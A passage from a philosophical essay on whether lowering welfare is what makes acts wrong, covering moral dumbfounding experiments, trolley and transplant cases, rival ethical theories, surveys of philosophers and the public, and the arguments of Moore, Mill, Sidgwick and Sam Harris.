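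That may be enough for people who already doubt that an unseen Vermeer has any value, but it won't satisfy those who think the forest is worth preserving for itself. But the last man is also a problem for anyone who explains harmless wrongs by the victim's rights. Ripstein's intruder violates your right to decide who enters a place that is yours, while the last man doesn't intrude on anyone.

### Do people believe that nobody is harmed?

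Philosophers can simply stipulate that an act harms nobody. Psychologists have asked whether people accept such stipulations.

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre, in twelve groups of 30 divided by city, age and social class. Participants heard about a family that ate its dog after a car killed it, a woman who cut up an old national flag to clean her bathroom, a son who broke a promise to visit his mother's grave, and a man who had sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. Haidt later reported that University of Pennsylvania students were the only group in which a majority (73%) tolerated the chicken story. Participants' answers about whether an act would bother them to watch predicted their verdicts better than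 their answers about whether it harmed anyone.

The researchers had tried to write stories without victims, but by Haidt's later count, people said someone was harmed in 38% of the 1,620 times they heard such a story.

In 2000 Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 University of Virginia students about a story in which an adult brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Only 20% of the students said this was all right. The rest often mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, and the interviewer countered that the story ruled these out. Many ran out of reasons but didn't change their minds, and said they just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding.

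Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman gave a simpler explanation in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). Across three studies, they found that participants tended to doubt that the siblings would be unharmed. These participants had a good reason for their verdict, even if an interviewer could make them seem to have none. After the researchers accounted for people who believed that harm was likely or that incest broke a moral rule, and questioned those whose answers seemed inconsistent, only one of 53 participants still appeared dumbfounded.

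Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward went further in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition* (2014), arguing from five studies that people automatically see harm in whatever they judge to be wrong. In one study, participants said whether acts such as defiling a Bible had victims. Those who had to answer quickly reported more victims than the others, but they should have reported fewer if people invented victims afterwards to justify their verdicts.

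Later studies support both sides. Matthew Stanley, Siyuan Yin and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) found that people judged "harmless" taboo acts more severely when they thought harm had been likely, and that drawing attention to harm that could have happened made their judgements harsher. People apparently appeal to risk unprompted, as the welfarist does. Cillian McHugh and colleagues (2020) objected that ticking a box to agree with a reason doesn't show that the reason produced the judgement. They counted people as having a reason only if they had also given it in their own words and, in two of the three studies, applied it consistently to other cases. Some participants were still dumbfounded by these standards. McHugh and others (2023) found the same in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa.

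Royzman and Borislow (2022) found many intentional harms that people don't judge to be wrong. This is evidence against the view that people call an act wrong simply because they see someone causing harm, but it doesn't show that anyone judges a truly harmless act to be wrong.

These studies describe how people judge, and we need a further premise to draw conclusions from them about what is wrong. If Royzman, Kim and Leeman are right, most people didn't believe that what Julie and Mark did was harmless, so their verdict is no evidence that harmless acts can be wrong. To conclude that the act would be permissible if it were harmless, we would have to assume that only harm makes acts wrong, which is the point in dispute. Gray and colleagues' findings bear on what makes acts wrong only if whatever people look for when they judge an act is also what makes it wrong. That premise could be false,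 just as people judge someone's age partly by their grey hair even though grey hair doesn't make anyone old.

Dumbfounding counts against people's verdicts only if a judgement they can't explain is worthless. Native speakers often can't say why a sentence is ungrammatical, but they are usually right that it is. One could reply that grammar depends on how speakers use the language, while moral truth may not depend on what people think.

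These experiments are much less relevant to the intruder and the watcher than to incest. Julie and Mark both agree to what they do, and people who condemn them may struggle to say what is wrong with it. But hardly anyone would find it hard to explain why the intruder's nap is wrong, since he didn't ask permission.

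## How rival accounts explain wrongness

Ripstein's intruder should have asked before using someone else's bed. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, describes a far more serious case. Five patients will die today without organ transplants. A surgeon could save all five by killing a healthy young man with the right blood type who has come in for a check-up. The surgeon asks him, and he refuses. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon may not operate.

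*Injustice and demands* presents a similar problem about a sheriff in an isolated Wild West town. Most people there believe Bob has committed a murder, but the sheriff knows Bob is innocent. Unless the sheriff hangs Bob now, a riot will break out and several people will die.

Suppose each of the six people in the surgeon's case would lose 240 point-years by dying. If the surgeon operates, the young man loses 240 and the other five avoid losing 1,200, so the total is 960 higher than if the surgeon does nothing. On the total reading, killing him is permissible, and if the baseline is the best available alternative, it is wrong not to kill him. On the individual reading, the surgeon and the sheriff both act wrongly, but nearly every useful policy is also wrong, including the day-only licence. These cases are therefore mainly a problem for the total reading.

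### How utilitarians reply

Utilitarians usually begin with side effects. If people heard that a surgeon had killed a man during a check-up, many would stay away from doctors and die of undiagnosed illnesses. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the story gets out and that 500 people would then die. The expected number of deaths from this side effect is five, more than the four lives that the operation saves on balance. If wrongness depends on expected welfare, the surgeon would act wrongly.

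Critics respond by adding details to the case. Crooked Timber's *Counterintuitive intuitions* lists the usual ones: the patients will recover, the source of the organs will stay secret, nobody will catch the surgeon, and the surgeon has good reason to believe all this. It doubts that the example works even then, partly because the patient who needs a heart may have two good lungs and two good kidneys. If the surgeon waits for that patient to die, those organs could save the other four and the young man would live too, so five people survive either way. But a critic can easily repair the example by supposing that illness has ruined the patients' other organs.

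Rule utilitarians hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. Those rules surely forbid killing patients and hanging innocent people. J.J.C. Smart objected that keeping a rule is mere rule worship when breaking it would do more good and would not weaken the rule.

The British philosopher R.M. Hare offered a different compromise, known as two-level utilitarianism. In everyday life, people should hold firm principles, including ones about rights, and be very reluctant to break them. They should consider total welfare only when choosing or revising those principles. In *Rights, Utility, and Universalization*, Hare (1984) replied to J.L. Mackie, who thought that rights needed a firmer place in moral theory. On Hare's approach, a good surgeon would never consider killing the young man. Our horror at the idea, on this approach,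 comes from a sound upbringing, and we have little reason to trust it in a situation so unlike those our upbringing prepared us for. The approach still implies that killing him would be the right act in the invented case, though it may be a good account of how surgeons should think.

Some utilitarians accept that verdict. Smart admitted in 1973 that his theory could require a sheriff to sacrifice an innocent person, though he wasn't happy about it. In *Survival Lottery*, the philosopher John Harris imagines a scheme that chooses healthy people at random to supply organs whenever one death could save two or more patients. The doctors defend the present system by saying they aren't responsible for deaths they could prevent only by killing the innocent. Two dying patients, Y and Z, answer that this assumes what is in dispute, because if doctors ought on balance to kill one person to save two,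 they are responsible for the two deaths when they don't.

Y and Z have a point, because if the six people in the surgeon's case didn't know which of them was healthy, all six would prefer a rule that gave them a five-in-six chance of living to one that gave them a one-in-six chance. But the young man knows he is healthy, and he never agreed to such a rule. If he had freely joined a survival lottery and accepted its protection for years, his refusal would seem much less decisive.

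These replies show that the test would forbid almost any real surgeon or sheriff to do such things, but the problem of explaining why the acts are wrong remains. On the total reading, the young man's death counts against the operation, but the five deaths it would prevent count for more, so the operation is wrong only because of what might happen to other patients. Most people think that the surgeon wrongs the young man himself, even if the hospital keeps the operation secret.

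### Who may turn a trolley

A natural explanation is that killing is worse than letting people die. The British philosopher Philippa Foot used this idea to contrast the surgeon with the driver of a trolley whose brakes have failed. Five workmen are on the track ahead and one is on a side track. The driver will kill either five people or one, so he may steer towards the one. The surgeon must choose between killing one person and letting five die.

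Thomson changes the case so that the driver has fainted and a bystander can throw a switch. The bystander would kill the one workman by throwing it, but would only let the five die by doing nothing. Thomson thinks it is permissible for him to throw the switch, so killing one can't always be worse than letting five die.

In another version, you are on a footbridge over the track, and you can save the five only by pushing a very heavy man into the trolley's path. Everyone Thomson asked thought this was wrong. The number of deaths is the same at the switch, on the footbridge and in the hospital, so a theory that permits only the first must rest on a difference in how the agent saves the five. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* (2014) asks whether any such difference matters in itself. In real life, attacking someone is usually much more likely to cause harm, and less likely to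 do good, than an act with a harmful side effect. People may be reacting to those odds even in a story where the outcomes are certain.

### Using people merely as means

Immanuel Kant held that we must treat humanity "always as an end and never as a means only". On this account, an act is wrong if it uses a person merely as a means. The surgeon uses the young man's body without his consent, and the sheriff uses Bob to calm a mob.

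Thomson considers a way to make the idea of using a person more precise. Suppose the one person vanishes just before the agent acts. If the agent could no longer save the five, he was using that person. The surgeon couldn't save his patients if the young man vanished, but the bystander could still turn the trolley onto an empty track.

Harm plays only a small part in the Kantian explanation of wrongness. Borrowing money with a false promise to repay uses the lender, even if she is too rich for the loss to matter to her. Kantians therefore don't need a baseline for measuring harm to condemn a hitman whose victim a second hitman would otherwise have killed.

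Two more of Thomson's cases cause trouble. In the first, the side track loops back towards the five, and only the body of the one workman would stop the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs him, just as the surgeon needs the young man. But Thomson can't believe that an extra piece of track makes a major moral difference. In the second, which comes from Foot, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. The hospital doesn't use the sixth patient, since it could still save the five if the room were empty. Thomson still thinks the hospital plainly must not make the gas.

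Parfit showed that the "merely as a means" test can also count permissible acts as wrong. He imagined a gangster who regards a coffee seller as he would a vending machine and would rob her if it were worth the trouble, but who pays for his coffee. The gangster's attitude is bad, but he does nothing wrong by buying the coffee. Kantians can answer that wrongness depends on whether people could consent to what someone does to them. This helps explain why buying the coffee is permissible, but it makes the account depend on a theory of what people could reasonably consent to.

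Kant's principle also protects only rational beings. He thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it makes people crueller to one another. On this view, the hens beside the depot have no claim of their own, and the welfare test seems much more convincing here.

### Rights as constraints

For Nozick, a right limits what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good the goal is. An act is wrong if it violates someone's rights. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly argued that rights "trump" utilities. The young man has a right not to be killed, and saving five people with his organs isn't enough to override it.

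This explains the surgeon's case simply, but the workman on the side track presumably has a right to life too. Thomson considers the suggestion that he lacks a right against the bystander because five other people are in danger. Five people are also in danger in the hospital, and nobody thinks that the young man there loses his right. If the workman lacks a right only because turning the trolley is permissible, his lack of a right can't explain why turning it is permissible. The risks that track workers accept with their jobs don't explain it either, because Thomson thinks that the bystander could still turn the trolley if all six people were young children.

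Thomson therefore grants that the bystander wrongs the workman, but permissibly. He redirects an existing threat so that it threatens fewer people, and the means he uses don't themselves violate the workman's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge violates his rights even if he lands unhurt. Wobbling the handrail he is leaning on doesn't avoid this problem, because the plan works only if the wobble topples him. The surgeon doesn't redirect a threat, since organ failure never threatened the young man. Thomson finds this exemption for redirected threats very plausible but admits that she can't see why it should exist. In 2008 she concluded that the bystander may not turn the trolley, partly because he wouldn't be required to give up his own life to save the five and shouldn't make somebody else do so.

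Frances Kamm offers a more detailed account. Very roughly, she permits a death caused by the greater good itself, but not one caused by a mere means to that good. When the trolley turns away from the five, they are already safe, and the same movement kills the workman. Making the gas is only a means to saving the patients, so the hospital may not release the fumes.

Such distinctions can look too fine to decide who lives. In *What a way to go*, the people left to die complain that they care whether they live, not whether somebody's choice counts as doing harm or allowing it. The complaint is forceful, but the young man also wants to live, and he can ask why the surgeon should treat his body as a store of organs for other people.

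Rights theorists must also decide whether high enough stakes can override a right. If scientists could use one man's body to grow organs for a million people, an absolute right would still forbid killing him. It might even forbid a treatment that would save millions but carried a tiny risk of killing one patient who hadn't agreed to it. Most rights theorists avoid this by allowing enough lives to outweigh a right, although no particular number seems special. A vague threshold isn't absurd, since there is also no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. But applying even a vague threshold requires people to compare the size of the gains and the harm.

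### One killing to prevent five

Suppose that five other surgeons are each about to kill a patient for organs, and you can stop them only by killing the young man yourself. If violating the right to life is so terrible, it seems strange that it is wrong to commit one violation to prevent five, since whatever makes one violation bad is present five times if you refuse. Scheffler argued in 1982 that defenders of constraints had not explained this.

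Nozick had already answered that rights are constraints on what each person may do, not goals. If they were goals, we should try to minimise violations by everyone, and could violate one person's rights whenever that reduced the total. This describes how constraints work, but someone who shares Scheffler's doubt wants to know why anything should work that way.

One explanation of the constraint against killing is that people have a special responsibility for their own acts, so you should avoid killing even if others then kill more people. Thomson's case of a repentant surgeon makes this hard to accept. The surgeon poisoned five patients, hoping to inherit their money, and they will die unless he finds organs for them. If he lets them die, he will have murdered five people, and if he kills the young man to save them, he will have killed only one. It would still be wrong for him to operate,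 so the constraint can't be a rule to minimize one's own killings. It seems to apply to what he does *now*, and Thomson asks why the present tense should matter so much.

Kamm instead explains the constraint by the victim's status. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five killings, then everyone, including the five, would be someone whom others may sometimes kill for the greater good. A constraint against such killing gives everyone a higher status, which Kamm calls inviolability. The other surgeons' murders don't lower anyone's status, because those murders remain forbidden. Kagan objects that people would also have a higher status if others had to do more to save them, and it isn't clear why protection from killing should matter more than a claim to rescue. And even if such a status would be good, we might not have it.

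A kind onlooker who cares equally about all six patients would presumably hope that more of them survive, so it seems odd that the act that would fulfil this hope would be wrong. But we often hope for things that it would be wrong to bring about. A transplant surgeon can hope that a heart becomes available tonight and still think it wrong to kill someone to provide one.

In 1982 Amartya Sen suggested that consequentialists could include constraints by letting the value of an outcome depend on who is judging it. The surgeon could then judge an outcome in which he kills one person to be worse than an outcome in which other people kill five. This makes constraints compatible with consequentialism but not with the welfare test, because the value of an outcome then depends on something other than people's welfare.

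None of these answers seems fully satisfying to me. Kamm's comes closest, because it explains why the young man himself has a complaint. The puzzle shows that a constraint can't rest simply on how bad it is when someone breaks it, since five violations would be worse than one.

### Several basic duties

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W.D. Ross argued that no single principle explains what we ought to do. He held that we have basic duties to keep promises, make amends for past wrongs, return favours, distribute happiness justly, help others, improve ourselves and avoid harming people. A weightier duty can override any of these. On this account, an act is wrong if another available act would fit the balance of our duties better.

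Ross's best argument against utilitarianism is a case in which keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. A utilitarian who has counted all the effects must say that you should break it. Ross thought that a much larger benefit could justify breaking a promise, but that a single extra unit could not.

Ross listed the duty not to harm people separately from the duty to help them, and thought it was normally stronger. The surgeon therefore acts wrongly if he harms one person to help five. But the bystander at the switch also harms one person to help five. If the duty not to harm is strong enough to make the surgeon's act wrong, it should make the bystander's act wrong too. Ross could say that the details of each case change the strength of the duties, but his list doesn't show which details matter or by how much.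 He thought that people have to judge this case by case.

Critics also complain that nothing explains why the duties on Ross's list belong together. Ross could fairly reply that a simpler theory isn't more likely to be true if it gets promises wrong. His view is probably the closest to how people ordinarily think about morality, but for the same reason it gives them little help when they disagree.

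### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. The theory lets a rescuer save the larger of two groups, but it has to forbid the surgeon from taking the young man's organs to save five patients. The young man has a reason to reject a principle that lets surgeons take people's organs, because he would die. But each of the five would die under a principle that forbids it. If four strangers' reasons can defeat three strangers' equally strong reasons in a rescue, the five patients' reasons seem to defeat the young man's.

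A contractualist can answer that he has another reason, because people need secure control over their own bodies. Scanlon used this idea to explain why Grey may keep his organ. Harris's lottery challenges this answer, since it would raise everybody's chance of a long life. If the lottery saved five people for each one it killed, someone who knew nothing about their own future health would have good reason to accept it. To reject the lottery, the contractualist must either give control more weight than a better chance of survival or consider people's objections only once we know who would lose. I find the first option plausible for organs, though it looks like a way of reaching a verdict we had already chosen.

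A common complaint about contractualism is that it gets things backwards. According to this complaint, people can reject a principle permitting torture because torture is wrong, so their right to reject it can't explain why torture is wrong. Scanlon answers that people must give reasons that don't assume the act is wrong, such as how much it would hurt. Many of these reasons concern harm, so loss of welfare is important on this account, but people may also object that a principle is unfair to them or takes away their control.

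### What a virtuous person would do

Virtue ethicists start with good character. Rosalind Hursthouse holds that an act is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. An act is wrong if such a person wouldn't do it, for example because it is cruel, dishonest or unjust. Discussing the sheriff's case in 1958, Elizabeth Anscombe said that anyone who even considered having an innocent person executed had a corrupt mind, and that she didn't want to argue with them.

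A virtuous surgeon wouldn't kill the young man, but she would still care about the five patients, because kindness requires concern for how people fare. On this account, harm matters because virtuous people take it seriously, not because a certain amount of it makes an act wrong.

But the surgeon's virtue doesn't seem to be what makes the killing wrong. If we asked her why she refused, she would probably talk about the young man, not her own character. A virtue ethicist can say that she refuses because the act is unjust, but that leaves open what makes it unjust, which a theory of rights might explain. Robert Johnson raised a different objection in 2003 with the example of a habitual liar who keeps a record of his lies in order to improve. A completely honest person would never do this, yet he is right to do it. Hursthouse could instead define the right act as the one a virtuous person would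 advise him to do, but that changes her account.

### What the rivals still have to measure

All five accounts can count the surgeon's act as wrong without adding up point-years. The trolley case is harder for them to explain, and most of them still need some way to measure harm.

| Account | Surgeon kills one to save five | Bystander turns the trolley | What it has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
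| Welfare test, total reading | Permissible, side effects aside | Permissible | Amounts that people can add up |
| Welfare test, individual reading | Wrong | Wrong | Each person's level against a baseline |
| Kant | Wrong | Permissible, unless the track loops back | Nothing for the ban itself |
| Rights (Thomson in 1985) | Wrong | Permissible | How serious a harm is, to decide how strong a right is |
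| Ross | Wrong | Unclear | Harms and benefits, roughly |
| Scanlon | Wrong, if control over one's body counts for enough | Probably permissible | How one person's burden compares with another's |
| Virtue ethics | Wrong | Unclear | Whatever a wise person would notice |

In Thomson's variations on the switch case, the bystander has to cross the workman's land or borrow his nail file without permission. Many people think he may, presumably because these rights are minor. In later work she held that a right is stronger the worse off its holder would be if it were infringed. A rights theorist who accepts this needs to know how much worse off the infringement would make the holder, and so has to choose a baseline for comparison.

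In the depot case, granting the licence neither uses the neighbours as means nor kills them, so a rights theorist must decide whether they have a right to quiet and how much noise would violate it. If every sound violated the right, the council could license almost nothing, which is also the result on the individual reading. If only serious noise violated it, someone would still have to measure how serious a loss of 0.1 is.

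A council following Ross would weigh its duty not to harm the neighbours against its duty to help the workers. It would need to know whether the neighbours' loss was large or small compared with the workers' gain, though not the exact totals. It would also need a baseline for harm, since refusing the licence makes 500 people near the other site worse off.

Scanlon's approach avoids totals but relies heavily on comparisons between people. Under the full licence, each of the 50 workers would be 0.1 points better off than under the day-only licence, while 250 neighbours would each be 0.1 points worse off. Every objection is the same size, so the council would choose the day-only licence because there are more neighbours. But if a worker's point is worth 1.6 of a neighbour's, each worker's objection is stronger than each neighbour's. The council would then have to decide whether the difference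 is large enough to matter, with no better evidence about the exchange rate than a utilitarian has.

Kant's ban avoids these problems most completely, because the surgeon uses the young man no matter what his life is worth. But Kant also thought we have a duty to help others, and someone who can't help everyone has to compare people's needs.

### What philosophers believe

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports a survey begun in late 2020, which 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited (23%) completed. Asked about normative ethics, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% towards deontology and 31% towards consequentialism. Deontological views, which include Kant's ethics and theories of rights, hold that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. Respondents could favour more than one answer, and of all those who answered, 25% chose only virtue ethics, 21%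 only consequentialism and 20% only deontology. The share who accept the welfare test is probably lower than either figure for consequentialism, since a consequentialist can value things besides welfare.

| Case | Act | Don't act | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 63% | 13% | 23% |
| Footbridge | 22% | 56% | 22% |

In the switch case, 1,101 philosophers would turn the trolley, but only 382 would push the man off the footbridge. So at least 719, about 41% of those who answered, would turn the trolley but did not favour pushing the man. Some consequentialists must be among those who did not favour pushing, because 532 respondents leaned towards consequentialism, more than would push the man.

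Most views changed little among the philosophers who answered both this survey and an earlier one in 2009. The largest shift on any question was towards not turning the trolley, by 5.9 percentage points on the researchers' measure. Support for consequentialism fell by 4 points.

The sample wasn't random. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely than others to respond, and women were less likely than men. When Bourget and Chalmers corrected for specialism and gender, few results changed by more than 3 points, but they could not correct for other factors that affected who responded. In a separate note, *Editors' thoughts*, they also accept a common complaint that the answers on offer often overlapped or left out other possibilities.

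### What other people believe

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger study of the public, based on answers from 70,000 people on a popular website. Averaged across countries, 81% would turn the trolley in the ordinary switch case, 72% would turn it onto the loop and 51% would push the man off the footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, although the percentages varied widely. People were more willing to sacrifice the one person in countries where it is easy to make new friends. The researchers suggest that where people can't easily replace their friends, they avoid opinions that might make them seem untrustworthy.

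The visitors chose to take part, and the researchers estimate that about a third were young men with a college education, so 51% is a poor estimate of what any country's population thinks. The order of the three cases is more convincing because it was the same everywhere, even though the percentages differed widely.

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, studied which features of trolley dilemmas affect people's moral judgements. They surveyed 27,502 people in 45 countries and divided them into Western, Southern and Eastern groups. In all three groups, people found a sacrifice less acceptable when the agent had to use physical force against the victim. On a scale from 1 to 9, force lowered the average acceptability rating by about 0.6 points in the Western group, 1.1 in the Southern and 0.9 in the Eastern.

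The researchers also tested whether force matters more when the victim's death is a means to saving the others. It clearly did in the Western group, but the main results were inconclusive elsewhere. As planned, those results excluded people who already knew such dilemmas, failed attention checks or found the questions confusing, which removed about 81% of the sample. The effect of force remained when everyone was included. Force then also mattered more in the Eastern group when the death was a means, but this pattern appeared only in the trolley cases, not in similar cases about a speedboat.

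Later work mostly supports the view that people across cultures rank these actions in the same order but accept them to different degrees. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, found that both English and Chinese participants were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone, but the Chinese participants were less willing to flip the switch than the English ones. Whether the trolley would kill people or only injure them made no clear difference. A utilitarian would also treat one injury against five like one death against five, so this result need not mean that people ignore the size of the harm.

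*Understanding How Moral Judgments Vary Across Cultures* (Couto, Pilati and Kakinohana, 2025) combined 57 samples from 23 countries. People again preferred sacrifices that didn't require force, but the effect was smaller in some cultures, including those with strict social norms.

Research outside industrial societies has produced mixed results. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people in a remote valley in Papua, Indonesia, were less inclined than Canadians to sacrifice one person to save several. *Small-scale utilitarianism* found high acceptance of such sacrifices among a farming people in Nicaragua. A theory that attributes the Western figures to schooling alone, or to life in large societies, could not easily explain both results.

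### How much this agreement supports

Agreement is better evidence when people reach it independently and are likely to be right about the subject. Agreement on the order of the trolley cases seems largely independent, because most people in the 42 countries can't have learned it from philosophy books. There is less reason to think the order is right, because few people would say on reflection that a killing is worse because the killer used his arms instead of a lever that opened a trapdoor. If force explains much of the difference between the switch and the footbridge, people's reluctance to push is weaker evidence of a constraint. But Bago and colleagues also found lower ratings in every group when a death was a means to saving the others, which Kantians think matters.

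None of the rival accounts fits the percentages neatly. If most people followed the ban on using someone merely as a means, acceptance should fall sharply when the track loops back. It falls by only 9 points there, and by another 21 on the footbridge. Thomson's 1985 theory fits that pattern better because it treats the loop like the ordinary switch, but it forbids the push that about half the website's visitors would have made.

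The surveys matter to anyone who defends the welfare test by appealing to common sense. Many people, including a large share of philosophers, would save five lives at the switch but refuse to do so on the footbridge, and the total reading can explain that only as a mistake or a response to side effects. An opponent can't appeal to universal agreement either, since roughly half of the answers on the website favoured pushing the man. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that philosophers' opinions are a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

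## What could show that the test is right

Neither opinion polls nor satisfaction surveys can settle whether lowering welfare makes an act wrong. The council can find out how much the neighbours lose from the noise, but no measurement shows that their loss makes the licence wrong. The most direct way to show this would be to establish that "wrong" means "lowers welfare". The test would then be true by definition, just as it is true by definition that bachelors are unmarried, and would need no further evidence.

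### Moore's open question

G.E. Moore (1903) argued in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that no such definition works. He considered, for example, the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". Even if we know that something fits this description, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good. If the definition were correct, we would only be asking whether we desire to desire what we desire to desire, which is plainly not what we want to know.

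The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) extends the argument to "right", and it works equally well for "wrong". Someone can agree that the full depot licence lowers total welfare by 10 point-years and still wonder whether granting it is wrong. If "wrong" meant "welfare-lowering", agreeing that the licence lowers welfare would already settle that question.

Critics reply that a correct definition can be surprising, because people don't always see everything their own concepts contain. But people usually come to find an ordinary definition trivial once they accept it, and that doesn't seem to happen with the welfare definition, even among committed utilitarians. Critics also object that two words can differ in meaning and still refer to one property. "Water" doesn't mean "H₂O", yet chemists discovered that water is H₂O, so wrongness might turn out to be the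 lowering of welfare. Moore's defenders answer that "water" refers to whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which leaves something for chemists to discover, whereas the meaning of "good" leaves nothing similar to discover. Philosophers still disagree about who is right.

In any case, the argument doesn't count against the welfare test, because the test is a criterion of wrongness, not a definition of it. Moore himself first claimed that "one ought to do x" means "x will produce the most good possible". Bertrand Russell pointed out in 1904 that this fails Moore's own test for definitions, since people who say we ought to produce the most good don't just mean that whatever produces the most good produces the most good. Moore gave up the definition, but in 1912 he still held that the right act is always the one that does the most good, which he now called self-evident.

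If wrongness depends on welfare but isn't the same thing, we need a way to discover that dependence. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Sam Harris, the Naturalistic Fallacy, and the Slipperiness of “Well-Being”* compares this to the way tiredness depends on the brain. We can discover that tiredness depends on the brain because we already know what it is like to feel tired, but there is no agreed way to detect wrongness. For example, suppose Blue has a lifetime welfare of 10 and Red has 5, and you can give either 6 more units to Blue or 5 more to Red. People who agree on all these figures still disagree about what you should do.

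### Mill's proof

Mill admitted that nobody can prove an ultimate end in the ordinary sense of "prove". In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism*, he gave an argument that he thought should persuade people anyway:

1. The only proof that something is visible is that people see it. Likewise, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.
2. Each person desires their own happiness.
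3. So each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to "the aggregate of all persons".
4. People desire other things for their own sake, such as virtue or money, only as parts of their happiness.
5. So happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and promoting it is the test of all conduct, including moral conduct.

Only the second step is fairly uncontroversial. Moore attacked the first in *Hedonism*, a later chapter of his book. "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worth desiring", and people desire many things that are not worth desiring.

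Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility*, replies that Mill was talking about evidence, not definition. When a ball looks red to us, we have evidence that it is red, although "red" doesn't mean "looks red". On this reading, part of desiring something is that it seems good to us, which is some evidence that it is good. This clears Mill of a silly mistake, but it also allows that some desires are misleading, such as the crowd's desire to see a man humiliated.

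The third step moves from each person's happiness to the general happiness. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, objected that if each person desires only their own happiness, nobody desires the general happiness, and an aggregate of people has no desires of its own. In the depot case, the workers want their jobs and the neighbours want quiet, but it doesn't follow that anyone wants the highest total happiness.

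Mill explained in a letter of 1868 that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then the sum of them must be a good. This argument requires A's happiness to be good, not merely good *for A*. Sayre-McCord thinks Mill took this for granted. Someone who wants a slice of cake usually wants it because they think the cake is good. In the same way, people may value their own happiness because it is happiness, not because it is theirs. If so, they have the same reason to value other people's. A determined egoist will reply that they value their happiness because it is theirs.

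The fourth step is a psychological claim. Mill's example is money, which people first want for what it buys and sometimes come to want for itself. He thought virtue could become part of someone's happiness in the same way. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) discusses a reading on which people who seem to want virtue for itself really want the pleasure they have come to associate with it. But a dying father who wants his daughter to visit his grave doesn't expect to enjoy the visits. Mill could reply that the visits are part of the father's happiness simply because he wants them, but then "happiness" would cover anything people want, and the proof would support a desire theory of welfare instead of Mill's hedonism.

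Even if the earlier steps succeed, the last step assumes that the right response to something good is to produce as much of it as possible. A prioritarian can agree that happiness is the only thing worth wanting and still give more weight to the workers' gains than to the neighbours' losses.

### Sidgwick's axioms

Sidgwick thought that the gap in Mill's proof could be filled only by a principle we can see to be true without deriving it from anything else. Many beliefs merely feel like that, so Sidgwick set four conditions. The principle must be clear and precise, survive careful reflection, be consistent with other principles that seem self-evident, and not be one that competent judges dispute. He thought that everyday rules about promises and truth-telling fail, but that three more abstract principles pass:

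- *Justice*: an act can't be right for one person and wrong for another merely because they are different people. There must be some relevant difference in their natures or circumstances.
- *Prudence*: a good doesn't matter more or less merely because of when it comes.
- *Benevolence*: each person ought to care about anyone else's good as much as their own, unless it is smaller, less certain or harder to bring about.

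Sidgwick derived the principle of benevolence from two claims. One is that, from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good matters more than anyone else's. The other is that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not just at one part of it. He found this principle as evident as the axiom that equals added to equals make equals.

Benevolence explains why a worker shouldn't count his own point-years double, but it doesn't determine what is good. Someone who thinks knowledge or beauty is good in itself could accept all three axioms. Sidgwick realised this and gave a separate argument that happiness is the only ultimate good.

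Hurka (2014) argues that Sidgwick went wrong by overlooking what Ross later called a *prima facie* duty, a duty that holds other things being equal. The rule "keep your promises" has exceptions, but it may have none once we add "other things being equal". Benevolence, too, may seem obvious only when we read it this way. Nearly everyone agrees that you shouldn't prefer your own smaller good to a stranger's greater one if nothing else is at stake. It is much less obvious that you should kill the surgeon's healthy patient to save the other five. If benevolence has to hold even in that case, it fails Sidgwick's condition about disagreement, since philosophers are divided over consequentialism.

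Sidgwick had another problem, which he never solved. Skorupski explains in *Three Methods and a Dualism* that Sidgwick concluded that reason supports both egoism and impartial concern for everyone, and that neither reduces to the other. An egoist can accept that nobody matters more than anyone else from the point of view of the universe, and still ask why they should take up that point of view.

### The worst possible misery for everyone

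In *The Moral Landscape*, Harris starts from the more concrete claim that a world in which every conscious being suffers as much as it possibly can is bad if anything is, and that we ought to avoid it. He concludes that morality is about the well-being of conscious creatures. Since their well-being depends on facts about the world and their brains, he thinks science can in principle discover what is right and wrong. He pictures the possibilities as a landscape whose peaks are different ways of flourishing and whose valleys are kinds of misery.

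Blackford (2010), in *Book review*, objects that the first premise isn't a scientific finding. Scientists can find out what makes people miserable, but Harris presupposes that we should care about the well-being of every conscious creature. Several other critics make the same objection and add that moral philosophers have always reasoned from a moral premise and some facts.

Blackford imagines Alice, who cares more about her own child than about total well-being. If "morally right" just means "maximises well-being", then telling her that maximising well-being is right only tells her that it maximises well-being. She can accept that definition and still ask why she should maximise well-being.

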